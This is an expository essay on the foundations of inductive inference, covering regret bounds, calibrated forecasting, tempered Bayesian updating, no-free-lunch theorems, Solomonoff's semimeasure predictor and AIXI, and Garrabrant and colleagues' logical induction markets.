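Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms on the right equal, and her expected regret is then at most

√((T/2) ln N)

With ten advisers and 10,000 days, the bound is about 107 mistakes, or 0.011 a day. If the best adviser is wrong on 2,000 days, she can expect to be wrong on at most 2,107. A million advisers would raise the bound only to 263. In exchange, she learns slowly. With ten advisers, η is about 0.043, so each mistake lowers an adviser's weight by only about 4% relative to those who were right.

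### Calibrated forecasts

Unlike regret, which compares a forecaster with other forecasters, calibration compares her forecasts with the actual weather. She is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives rain a probability of 0.7, about 20% of the days when she gives it 0.2, and so on.

Philip Dawid proved in "The Well-Calibrated Bayesian" (1982) that a coherent forecaster who conditionalizes on each day's weather gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. Let each day's surprise be 1 minus her forecast if it rains, and 0 minus her forecast if it doesn't. The expected surprise is zero by her own credences every morning, whatever has happened before. She therefore expects her surprises to average out to zero over the days on which she says 0.7, or over any other set of days she can pick out in advance, provided there are enough of them.

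The forecaster's certainty comes from her own prior, as it did in the convergence theorems that Belot criticized. David Oakes showed in 1985 that it can badly mislead her. In the version of his argument that *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) uses, it rains on every day when her rule gives rain a probability below 0.5, and on no other day. Such a sequence exists for any rule that turns past weather into a definite forecast, whether or not the rule is coherent. A coherent forecaster would never have expected this weather, because she gives each day's outcome a probability of at most 1/2, and so gives the first hundred days a credence of at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

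In a 1998 paper, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence, up to an arbitrarily small error, if she draws each forecast at random from a suitable distribution that depends on the past. The weather may depend on her past forecasts and her method, but not on today's draw.

Sergiu Hart found a short proof of this in 1995 and wrote it up in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022). The proof treats forecasting as a game against a rainmaker who chooses the weather, possibly at random. If the forecaster knew his strategy, she could be calibrated by announcing the true chance of rain each morning. When the number of days and the list of permitted forecasts are finite, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a player who may randomize can guarantee as much by choosing her strategy first as by choosing it after seeing her opponent's. The forecaster therefore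 has a single strategy that works against every rainmaker. The proof also shows that k³ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/k, so a thousand days are enough for 0.1 and a million for 0.01.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. When the weather repeats a cycle of seven wet days and three dry ones, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 every morning is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who gives it 1 before each wet day and 0 before each dry one. Only the second helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella. A learner therefore also needs low regret against informative advisers. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) explains that both aims are cases of what David Blackwell called approachability, in which the learner keeps a list of running averages and steers them towards a target. For regret, these are her average shortfalls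 against each adviser, which she tries to bring down to zero or below. For calibration, they are her average errors at each forecast value, which she tries to bring close to zero.

### What a randomized forecaster believes

Suppose Foster and Vohra's method makes the forecaster equally likely to announce 0.49 or 0.50, and she draws 0.49. That number is hard to accept as her credence in rain, because she would have announced 0.50 on the same evidence if the draw had gone the other way, and the draw has no bearing on the weather. A bookie who knew the method could also exploit her by buying a ticket on rain from her for 49 cents if she draws 0.49 and selling her one for 50 cents if she draws 0.50. He would make half a cent on average, whatever the chance of rain.

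Her credence might instead be the average of the numbers she could have drawn, 0.495. This average doesn't depend on the draw, and multiplying such averages day by day gives a coherent prior over whole sequences. But a forecaster who announces the average is deterministic, so Oakes's construction produces a sequence on which she is miscalibrated. Replacing the random announcements with a single credence therefore loses the guarantee.

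A more appealing answer is that she believes the chance of rain is about a half and has no opinion about the third decimal place. Sham Kakade and Foster supported something like this in 2004 by relaxing the test so that days with nearly equal forecasts count almost as if the forecasts were the same. They showed that a deterministic forecaster can then be calibrated on every sequence. Against Oakes's weather, such a forecaster can stay near 0.5, a little above on dry days and a little below on wet ones. The ordinary test puts these days in separate groups, each with a large error. When the relaxed test groups them together, it has rained on about half of them. On this reading, the randomness is a way to pass an unreasonably sharp test. But her belief still has no exact value, which the standard theory doesn't allow.

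### Slower updating

The regret bound for log loss supports the same update as the diachronic Dutch book argument. For other losses, the two can recommend different updates. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports such a difference in experiments on Bayesian linear regression.

The task was to predict a quantity y from up to 50 variables. Every hypothesis in the prior made y a weighted sum of some of the variables plus random noise of constant variance. Grünwald and van Ommen generated half of the data in roughly this way, with y equal to 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise. In the other half, chosen by tossing a fair coin, y and all the variables were zero. The prior therefore included the correct formula for predicting y, and the hypotheses were wrong only in assuming that the noise had the same variance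 for every observation.

Although the zeros lie exactly on the correct formula, ordinary conditionalization did very badly over 30 runs. It favoured formulas with far too many variables, and until about 100 observations its average squared error was around three times that of the best formula. It eventually recovered, but took longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When the noise really was constant, it did excellently with either number.

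The remedy was a tempered update, which raises the probability of the data to a power η between 0 and 1:

new weight of h ∝ (prior weight of h) × P_h(data)^η

With η = 1 this is conditionalization, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. The forecaster who began with equal credence in a 0.7 and a 0.4 chance of rain conditionalized on seven wet days out of ten and reached a credence of 0.86 in the 0.7 chance. With η = 0.5 she would have reached only 0.71.

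SafeBayes, Grünwald's method for choosing η, tries a range of values (here, 25 between 1 and 1/256). For each value, it calculates the average log loss of a forecaster who, before each observation, draws one hypothesis at random from the tempered weights and predicts with that alone. It then picks the value with the lowest total loss. On the troublesome data, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy as it did on data with constant noise. Half of the troublesome observations carried almost no information, so no method could be expected to do much better. On the data with constant noise, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary conditionalization.

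Their simpler example suggests why slower updating helps. Suppose an agent considers only two biases for a coin, 0.2 and 0.8, but the coin is fair, so both hypotheses are equally wrong. If 55 of the first 100 tosses land heads, conditionalization gives her odds of about a million to one in favor of 0.8, and she may later become as confident in 0.2. With many false hypotheses, there is a good chance that a bad one is ahead at any given time.

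In the main experiment, ordinary conditionalization did well on log loss, the measure for which it has a guarantee. For about the first hundred observations, its log loss was even lower than that of the best single hypothesis. The complicated formulas all agreed about the zeros and disagreed elsewhere, so their average predicted the zeros very confidently, which lowered its log loss by more than its poor predictions elsewhere raised it. That does not help someone who wants to predict y. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary conditionalization to anyone who cares only about log loss, and tempering to those who care about squared error.

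Tempering violates conditionalization, the rule Lewis and Teller defend with a Dutch book argument. Before she has seen any weather, the same forecaster has credence 0.55 in rain today and 0.325 in rain both today and tomorrow. If it rains today, her credence in rain tomorrow would be 0.591 under conditionalization, but it is 0.571 under tempering with η = 0.5. If she announced this plan and bet at these prices, a bookie could make a sure profit.

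A subjective Bayesian can fairly reply that someone who suspects the noise varies shouldn't start with a prior that rules this out, and that she can coherently add hypotheses with varying noise. That would probably have worked in this experiment. But Grünwald and van Ommen point out that a general cure would require a set of hypotheses that includes every mixture of its members, which isn't practical for problems like theirs. They also tried choosing η by standard Bayesian means, but this picked values that were too high, so the agent needs a check that doesn't depend on her prior to notice that it is misleading her.

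Several standard non-Bayesian ways of choosing variables also had severe problems with the same data, which Grünwald and van Ommen call "evilly chosen", so the experiment doesn't show that Bayesian methods are worse than the usual alternatives. They leave open how often real data behave like this. Statisticians have since proposed other ways of choosing η, and *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares several of them. The best update depended on how the agent's errors would be penalized. This matters for the choice between the two traditions because, on the consistency account, the penalties have no influence on how she should respond to evidence.

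### No free lunch

A sceptic can ask why it matters to do as well as the best adviser on a particular list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, examine results that seem to imply that every list, and every way of learning, is equally good.

If each of three days is either wet or dry, there are eight possible sequences and 128 rules for predicting each day from the days before. Every rule, including "expect the same as yesterday" and "expect the opposite", is right on all three days in one sequence, wrong on one day in three sequences, wrong on two days in three sequences, and wrong on all three days in one sequence. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule has an expected error rate of one half. David Wolpert, who proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

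Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to averaging over all sequences as if they were equally likely, which means using the uniform measure that Carnap rejected. Schurz, whom they cite, adds that someone with this prior is certain in advance that the world is irregular. No learning method helps in such a world because there is nothing to learn. A weaker result still holds, namely that any fixed rule from data to predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well.

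The weaker result is compatible with regret bounds, which don't guarantee success in every situation. Suppose the forecaster tries to cover every situation by using one adviser for each of the 2ᵀ possible sequences of outcomes over T days, and each adviser predicts its sequence with certainty. One adviser will be perfect, but the regret bound ln N is now T ln 2, or about 0.69 a day, which is the log loss from forecasting 0.5 every day. She will in fact forecast 0.5 every day, because the equally weighted average of these advisers is the uniform measure. To learn anything, she has to leave some advisers out or give them less weight.

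Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore distinguish a rule that takes only data from a method that takes both data and a model, such as a prior or a hypothesis class. One such method picks whichever member of the class has made the fewest errors so far. If the observations are independent draws from one source, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best member by at most √(ln N / 2n), for N members and n observations. The per-round bound for exponential weights is the same, but it holds without any assumption about the source. Picking the member with the most errors leads just as reliably to the worst one. So the first method, unlike its opposite, has a justification relative to any class of moderate size. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about simplicity: no class of hypotheses works well everywhere, but the guarantee relative to a class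 still holds.

The choice of hypothesis class still needs justification. An agent can support it with earlier experience, but she learned from that experience by using another class, which needs justification in turn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this regress and say that the question of an absolute justification reduces to the original problem of induction.

### Schurz's defence of induction

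Gerhard Schurz thinks that regret bounds can also help with David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that we cannot justify expecting the future to resemble the past without assuming that it will. Schurz doesn't try to prove that it will. He starts from a mathematical result about meta-induction, his name for weighting the available prediction methods by their past success. Someone who does this will in the long run do as well as the best of those methods in any possible world. If a crystal-gazer keeps outperforming the meteorologists, the meta-inductivist will end up following the crystal-gazer. Schurz then adds the empirical premise that methods projecting past patterns have so far done better than crystal-gazing, and concludes that the meta-inductivist should now use them.

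This argument avoids Hume's circle because its first step assumes nothing about nature and its second relies only on a policy defended in the first. But meta-induction is useless if every available method is useless. Its error bound is also useful only over a long run, since a bound of 107 errors rules out nothing for someone who makes only fifty predictions.

Goodman's riddle is a problem for the second step. Suppose one adviser predicts that every emerald will be green, and 10,000 others each predict that emeralds will be green until some date and blue after it, with a different date for each adviser. Exponential weights still guarantees low regret, at most about 215 over 10,000 observations against the best of the 10,001 advisers. But after 5,000 green emeralds, the adviser who always says "green" has the same perfect record as the 5,000 or so whose dates are still to come. Past success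 gives no reason to prefer him, and nearly all of these advisers predict that the last emerald will be blue. To favour "green" for that emerald, the meta-inductivist must give the "green" adviser more weight from the start, which is what a Bayesian does with a prior.

### The least favourable prior

Priors also reappear in the mathematics of regret. Suppose the forecaster predicts the weather for only two days. Her loss each day is the distance between her forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). She has two advisers, one who always says 1 and one who always says 0. She says 0.5 on the first day, and on the second she gives probability 1 to a repeat of the first day's weather.

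| | Wet-wet | Wet-dry | Dry-wet | Dry-dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her loss | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Better adviser's loss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No method can guarantee regret below 0.5. If a fair coin decides the weather, every method has an expected loss of 1, while whichever adviser does better loses 0.5 on average. Every method's expected regret is then 0.5, so its worst-case regret is at least that. The smallest regret she can guarantee therefore equals the expected regret of a Bayesian who thinks a fair coin decides the weather.

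Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, prove this in general for learners who choose from a closed and bounded convex set and have bounded convex losses. The best worst-case regret equals the expected regret of an ideal Bayesian, who knows the distribution of the data, under whichever distribution makes that regret largest. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) states a similar result as

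min over policies of max over priors of expected regret = max over priors of min over policies of expected regret

The prior that attains the maximum on the right is called the least favourable prior. The proof, like Hart's, uses von Neumann's theorem. Similar equalities hold when the learner sees only the results of her own choices, though *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) warns that they are more subtle in that setting.

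Researchers use the duality to prove regret bounds with Bayesian arguments. *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015), for example, bounds what a learner can achieve against an adversary by analysing how well a Bayesian would do under each possible prior. Sometimes the least favourable prior is simple enough to calculate. For a single trial that compares J treatments, *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) finds one concentrated on just J possible sets of treatment effects.

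This narrows the gap between the traditions, since someone who minimizes worst-case regret can do no better than a Bayesian with a suitably pessimistic prior. But only the amounts of regret are equal, and a method that is optimal for that prior may not minimize worst-case regret. For example, a Bayesian who is certain that a fair coin decides each day's weather is indifferent between all forecasts, so she might say "rain" on both of two days. If both are dry, her regret is 2. Adding a term to the objective that penalizes extreme choices can remove such ties, and *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (2023) uses such a term to derive a method with a worst-case guarantee from a worst-case prior.

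The least favourable prior is also hard to regard as anyone's belief. In the two-day example it is again the uniform measure, which rules out learning, yet the method that does best in the worst case does respond to the first day's weather. In general, the least favourable prior depends on the list of advisers, the measure of loss and the number of days. A forecaster who adopted it as her credences would have to change her opinion of next week's weather whenever someone extended the contest by a day.

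## Universal prediction with probabilities that sum to less than one

A regret bound is only as useful as the list of advisers it covers. In 1963 Putnam proved that no program can do nearly as well as every forecasting method that a computer could run. A forecaster that did would eventually pick up any pattern that a program could produce.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticizing Carnap's attempt to define how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. In Sterkenburg's simplified version, Putnam required two things of such a definition. First, it should learn every computable sequence. If a program could generate the weather, for example, then from some day on the definition should give each day's actual weather a probability above 0.5. Second, it should be computable itself, because otherwise nobody could use it as a method.

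No predictor can do both. Take any computable predictor and construct a sequence of weather like this:

1. Calculate the predictor's probability of rain for the first day.
2. If it is above 0.5, make the day dry. Otherwise, make it wet.
3. Calculate the probability of rain for the next day, given the weather so far, and apply the same rule.
4. Continue in this way forever.

The predictor never assigns the actual outcome a probability above 0.5. The sequence is computable, because a program that contains the predictor can work out each day's weather in turn. Oakes later used the same device against calibration.

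When applied to Laplace's rule, the construction produces wet and dry days that alternate forever. The rule starts at 1/2, so the first day is wet. Its forecast rises to 2/3, so the second day is dry, which brings the forecast back to 1/2, and the cycle repeats. The forecaster could add this pattern to her prior, but she would then have a new computable predictor, with a new sequence on which it fails. So no computable probability distribution learns every computable sequence.

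Carnap answered that an inductive method needn't learn them all. He thought no physicist would seriously consider a law on which, say, the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam insisted that scientists could establish such a law if it were true. He also thought scientists had a better method than Carnap's, which was to predict with the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method settles on it. Sterkenburg replies that the proposals come from outside the method. A Bayesian who can use the same proposals does just as well, and the diagonal argument also applies to a scientist whose hypotheses come from a fixed program.

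A mixture of all computable distributions, each with some positive weight, is a coherent predictor that learns every computable sequence. By Putnam's argument this mixture can't be computable, and the obstacle is listing the distributions. A program that seems to calculate a distribution may run forever on some sequence of weather, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

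### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 a kind of mixture that keeps the programs that get stuck, and Leonid Levin later gave it a rigorous form. Imagine a universal computer, which can imitate any other. It reads fair coin tosses as its program and prints a sequence of wet and dry days, without ever erasing anything. The weight M(x) of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular program of n binary digits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so

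M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out any program whose opening digits alone already produce x. A ten-digit program contributes 1/1,024 and a twenty-digit one about a millionth, so strings with short programs get most of the weight. The forecast for rain after x is the weight of "x, then wet" divided by the weight of x.

A toy computer with just sixteen programs, each four digits long, shows how weight goes missing:

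| What the programs print | Number of programs | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wet, then wet | 5 | 5/16 |
| Wet, then dry | 4 | 4/16 |
| Wet, then nothing more | 1 | 1/16 |
| Dry first | 6 | 6/16 |

The string "wet" has a weight of 10/16. Its two continuations have weights of 5/16 and 4/16, so after one wet day the forecast is 0.5 for rain and 0.4 for a dry day. The other 0.1 belongs to a program that has halted or gone into a loop. A semimeasure is an assignment like this, in which the parts may sum to less than the whole.

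On a universal computer, the weights of a string's possible continuations always sum to less than the weight of the string itself, because some program prints the string and then stops. Nobody can filter out all such programs in advance, because one that has printed nothing for a million steps may be in an endless loop or about to print again.

A program can still approximate M(x) from below. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds each one's weight once its output begins with x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x), but we can't tell at any point how much weight remains to be added.

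M also dominates every other semimeasure that a program can approximate in this way. For each rival ν there is a positive number c such that, for every string x,

M(x) ≥ c·ν(x)

This holds because the universal computer can imitate the machine behind ν after reading a fixed set of instructions, and c is the probability that those instructions come up. If they are 100 binary digits long, the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor never exceeds its rival's by more than about 69, by the same reasoning as for a finite list of advisers. The rivals include all computable distributions, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that if any one of these is true, the predictor learns it with probability 1. Because Solomonoff kept the programs that get stuck, a program can list his class and one member dominates all the others, whereas no computable distribution dominates all the other computable distributions.

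### What the missing weight means

If the forecaster treats 0.5 and 0.4 as fair prices, at which she will either buy or sell, she can be sure to lose, as in the earlier Dutch books. She sells one ticket on rain and one on a dry day for 90 cents in total, then pays out a dollar whatever the weather. If the weather has a computable source, both forecasts converge to the true chances, and their sum approaches one but never reaches it. So a predictor can have a very general learning guarantee and still be open to a Dutch book, at least if its forecasts are two-sided prices and one of the two tickets must pay.

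Campbell denies that a 0 or a 1 must come next. In *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* (2013), Campbell imagines a black box that has fallen to Earth and prints 0s and 1s. It might never print anything again, and the missing 0.1 is the probability that it has finished. If it has, the forecaster keeps her 90 cents and pays nothing, so her loss is no longer certain. If she also sells a 10-cent ticket on the output having ended, her prices add up to a dollar. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that every semimeasure with a total weight of 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences together.

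This makes the predictor coherent, but only by giving it a belief that the forecaster may not share, since she has no doubt that there will be weather tomorrow. Even for the black box, nobody could ever pay out on the third ticket, because another digit might follow a silence of any length. Sterkenburg (2026) adds in *Solomonoff Induction* that if binary sequences can encode any prediction problem, they should also be able to encode the end of the world without any missing probability.

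The same question arises for AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which chooses its actions using a version of Solomonoff's predictor. Some researchers interpret the missing weight as AIXI's credence that it will die. An informal essay about Wyeth and Hutter's research, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, finds this interpretation forced. The predictor treats an ending as likely after any history that is simple to describe, even if nothing in it threatens the agent, and AIXI could expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its observations to stop.

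Solomonoff treated the gap as a defect and removed it by normalization. After each string, he divided the missing weight between the two forecasts in proportion to their size, so 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.556 and 0.444. The resulting distribution is coherent and never gives a string less weight than M does, so it keeps M's dominance, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. According to the paper, it can also learn the predictable digits of a sequence in which an adversary chooses some of the others, which M fails to do.

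No program can approximate the normalized distribution from below. Suppose one could, and its running totals for the first day had reached 0.55 for rain and 0.44 for a dry day. Because the true values sum to 1, the probability of rain would have to lie between 0.55 and 0.56. Running the program longer would narrow this range to any desired width, and the same method would work for longer strings. The distribution would therefore be computable, but Putnam proved that no computable distribution learns every computable sequence. So a predictor can't be universal, coherent and approximable from below. M can be both universal and approximable from below because its probabilities can sum to less than 1. The remaining 0.01 may never be assigned to either outcome, so the range may stop narrowing.

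*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the normalized probabilities can still be computed in the limit. A program's estimates converge to the right value, but they can go up as well as down before they do. A stricter fix excludes every program with a finite output, and the resulting probabilities may not be computable even in the limit.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer to treat the missing weight as imprecise belief. A stuck program makes no further predictions, so its 0.1 could go to either kind of weather. The forecaster's belief is then a credal set containing every distribution that gives each event at least its weight under the semimeasure. In the example, her probability of rain runs from 0.5 to 0.6 and her probability of a dry day from 0.4 to 0.5. She can avoid a sure loss by selling bets only at the upper ends of these ranges, without having to believe that the weather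 might end.

She also needs a way to choose between acts. Wyeth and Hutter study the rule that values each act at its lowest expected utility across the set. An act that pays $10 if it rains and $20 if it doesn't is worth $14, because the worst case assigns the spare 0.1 to rain. AIXI's usual definition gives no further reward once a history ends. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the rule gives the same values as that definition, because the worst way for a history to continue is also with no further reward.

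With other rewards, how the gap is interpreted can change what an agent should do. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent asks each day for a reward of 1 or 2. Whenever it asks for 2, the sequence has an even chance of stopping before the agent receives that reward. The first day's reward counts at half its value, the second day's at a quarter, and so on. Always asking for 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, always asking for 2 is worth 2/3. If stopping means that the model makes no further predictions, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 every day, and always asking for 2 is worth 4/3.

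Worst-case values also have a computational advantage, because a program can approximate them from below if it can approximate the weights and utilities from below. This may not be possible when the agent assigns its own utility to an ending, because the weight of an ending is a difference between other weights and may decrease as more programs produce output. But convenience is a weak reason to assume the worst, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the gap as ignorance doesn't in itself justify doing so.

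### Whether Solomonoff escapes Putnam

All these interpretations assume that the predictor achieves something Putnam's argument seemed to rule out. Sterkenburg doubts that it does. A program can approximate M from below, but the forecaster announces a ratio of two of M's weights, and this ratio can rise or fall as the program finds more weight for each. If the program has found 0.30 for "x, then wet" and 0.50 for x, the forecast is 0.6. If those totals later rise to 0.31 and 0.62, the forecast drops to 0.5.

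Sterkenburg uses another diagonal argument to prove that no program can approximate these forecasts from below. Suppose a program could. We can then build a sequence in which every day is wet until the program shows that the forecast for rain has passed 0.5. This must happen eventually, because endless rain is a computable sequence and the predictor learns every computable sequence. We then add one dry day and repeat these steps forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives rain a probability above 0.5 on each of its infinitely many dry days, so it fails to learn the sequence, which is a contradiction.

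The forecasts are therefore computable only in the limit. Counting every predictor that is computable in the limit as a possible method does not avoid Putnam's problem, because his construction works within this larger class too. No predictor in the class learns every sequence that the class can produce. The same is true at each higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable functions.

Such a forecast also seems unusable. The forecaster has to announce a number each morning, so she must stop the approximation at some point. She can only follow a computable rule for when to stop, which makes her announcements computable, so they fail on some computable sequence.

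A defender could give up on computability and value the predictor only because it learns every computable sequence. Sterkenburg points out that the plain mixture of all computable distributions also does this, and its probabilities sum to 1. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it removes the reason for accepting incoherent forecasts.

 Incoherence bought only weights that a program can approximate from below, and the forecasts themselves don't inherit that property.

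Solomonoff's theory also gives no reason to prefer one universal computer over another, even though two of them can give the same string weights that differ by any factor. Defenders often reply that the differences fade as data come in, and that real predictors can approximate the ideal by limiting the length and running time of programs. Sterkenburg reports Neth's objection that these replies conflict. The differences fade because the ideal predictors learn every computable distribution, but no computable approximation does. Besides, any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of computer and limits, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out very little.

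Putnam also wanted inductive logic to use a language rich enough for science, including its mathematics, which makes computability even harder to achieve. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir that gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood 0. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because it would then also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The probabilities are therefore not even computable in the limit. Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker framework, based on what is provable from the axioms of arithmetic instead of on what is true. Some of the probability assignments it allows are definable in arithmetic, but none are computable.

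## Beliefs about mathematics under limited computing power

If the probability axioms cover every mathematical truth, a forecaster must be certain even of digits of π that she can't calculate. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. It rules out assigning a credence of 1/10 to each of the ten possible values of π's 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit, although this assignment looks sensible and the ten credences sum to 1.

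Bayesian decision theory can leave an agent with limited computing power without usable advice. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider a choice between 0.6 for certain and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The theory recommends calculating the digit and choosing it over the 0.6 if it is 1. Nobody can do that calculation or knows a quick way to guess remote digits better than chance, so the sensible choice is surely the 0.6.

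Probability theory was built for uncertainty that thinking can't resolve, such as how a hidden coin landed. Uncertainty about a digit of π is different, because thinking for longer can resolve it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces this complaint about probability theory back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. An obvious repair, letting the forecaster ignore an implication until somebody has proved it, doesn't tell her what to believe in the meantime, when she may suspect a connection that she can't prove.

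### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookies but limit their computing power. In their market, a ticket on a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day the forecaster posts prices at which she will both buy and sell, while a slow theorem-prover adds to a public list of proven sentences. The bookies are programs called traders, which decide each day how many tickets to buy or sell. A trader can use all the prices so far, but its running time on day n can't exceed some fixed power of n, such as n². Computer scientists call this polynomial time and treat it as a rough standard of efficiency.

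Some tickets never pay out, because no proof settles their sentences either way. The value of a trader's holdings therefore depends on which worlds are still plausible. A world marks every sentence true or false, and it is plausible if it fits the public list and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a trader buys ten tickets on a sentence A at 20 cents each and ten on a sentence B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If "A or B" later appears on the list, the tickets are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if nobody proves A or B separately.

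A trader exploits the market if its possible net losses, across all days and plausible worlds, are limited but its possible net gains are not. For example, if the forecaster prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader exploits her by buying one ticket a day. The trader risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and gains 50 cents a day afterwards. The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploit the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is called a logical inductor.

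The traders' orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise suitable prices might not exist. For example, a sentence could be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or more would make money at any price. If the trader's orders have to change gradually from buying to selling, it does nothing at some price in between.

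### How the algorithm finds the prices

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct repeats four steps each day:

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and ignores any order that a program fails to produce in time. This list includes every polynomial-time trader. The trader in position k starts trading on day k.
2. Cap their budgets. Each trader has one copy with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. If a trade could lose a copy more than its budget in some plausible world, the algorithm shrinks the trade.
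3. Combine their trades. A single "trading firm" places the orders of all the copies, after dividing those of trader k with budget b by 2^(k+b).
4. Find prices at which the firm can make almost nothing.

The last step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Given a list of prices for the sentences the firm might trade, an adjustment rule raises each price by the number of tickets the firm would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Since the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only tickets that already cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. After any number of days,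 its total gain is less than $1.

No trader can then exploit the market. If one could, some copy of it with a large enough budget would make unlimited gains. The firm receives a fixed fraction of those gains, and all the other copies together can cost it at most $2, because their budgets are capped and their orders scaled down. The firm's gains would therefore also be unlimited, which is impossible because they never reach $1.

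### What the prices learn

The proofs of most theorems about logical inductors show that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could make money from the defect.

The simplest theorem is that the price of every sentence converges. The proof uses the same buy-low, sell-high argument as the convergence theorem for a single Bayesian. Unlike that theorem, this one has no exceptions of probability 0, so Belot's complaint about such exceptions doesn't apply.

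The limiting prices are also coherent. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute, and they obey the probability axioms for the sentences that are neither. Reaching the right limit on theorems would be a modest achievement by itself, since a forecaster could do so by pricing every sentence at zero until its proof appeared. Logical inductors are interesting because they can recognize patterns long before the proofs arrive.

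Suppose a program takes a whole number n and always prints 0, 1 or 2, but its running time grows enormously with n and nobody can prove that this holds for every n. For each n, consider the sentence "given n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". Proving it requires running the program, which may take until long after day n. Nevertheless, the sentence's price on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If it fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a ticket, wait for the proof and gain at least 5 cents. The same holds for any series of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose unproved formulas kept turning out to be correct.

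Suppose the sentence for day n is about a digit of π so remote that nobody can calculate it by then. If no method available to the traders can pick out days on which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. It moves to $0 or $1 once the theorem-prover has proved or refuted the sentence. The prices of the ten possible digits also approach a total of $1 long before anyone knows which digit is right. So the forecaster should learn to give her original answer of 1/10, although the requirement of logical omniscience rules it out.

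Among sentences that a logical inductor prices at about 80 cents on their own day, the proportion that are true converges to about 80% if it converges at all. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often, but it can swing widely in between. In one example, the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group is either all true or all false, depending on a single remote digit of π. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence, but it looks very badly calibrated after a billion true sentences in a row. Logical inductors do better when the traders can learn each answer before the next prediction is due. In that case, the average error goes to zero.

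A version of Oakes's weather can be built from sentences, one for each day, that are true exactly if their own price that day is below 50 cents. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences converge to 50 cents, so closely that no trader can predict which side of 50 cents a price will fall on. Kakade and Foster's deterministic forecaster did much the same against Oakes's weather, under a test that treated nearly equal forecasts alike. The traders must likewise treat nearly equal prices alike.

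Learning has a limit here too, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than $1 even if the sentence is true. For example, a logical inductor comes to expect that any particular search for a contradiction in the usual axioms of arithmetic will fail, but it never becomes certain that all such searches will fail. Another method might do better on such claims, but no computable method can both be coherent in the limit and become certain of every generalization as it sees all the instances.

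### A list of prices

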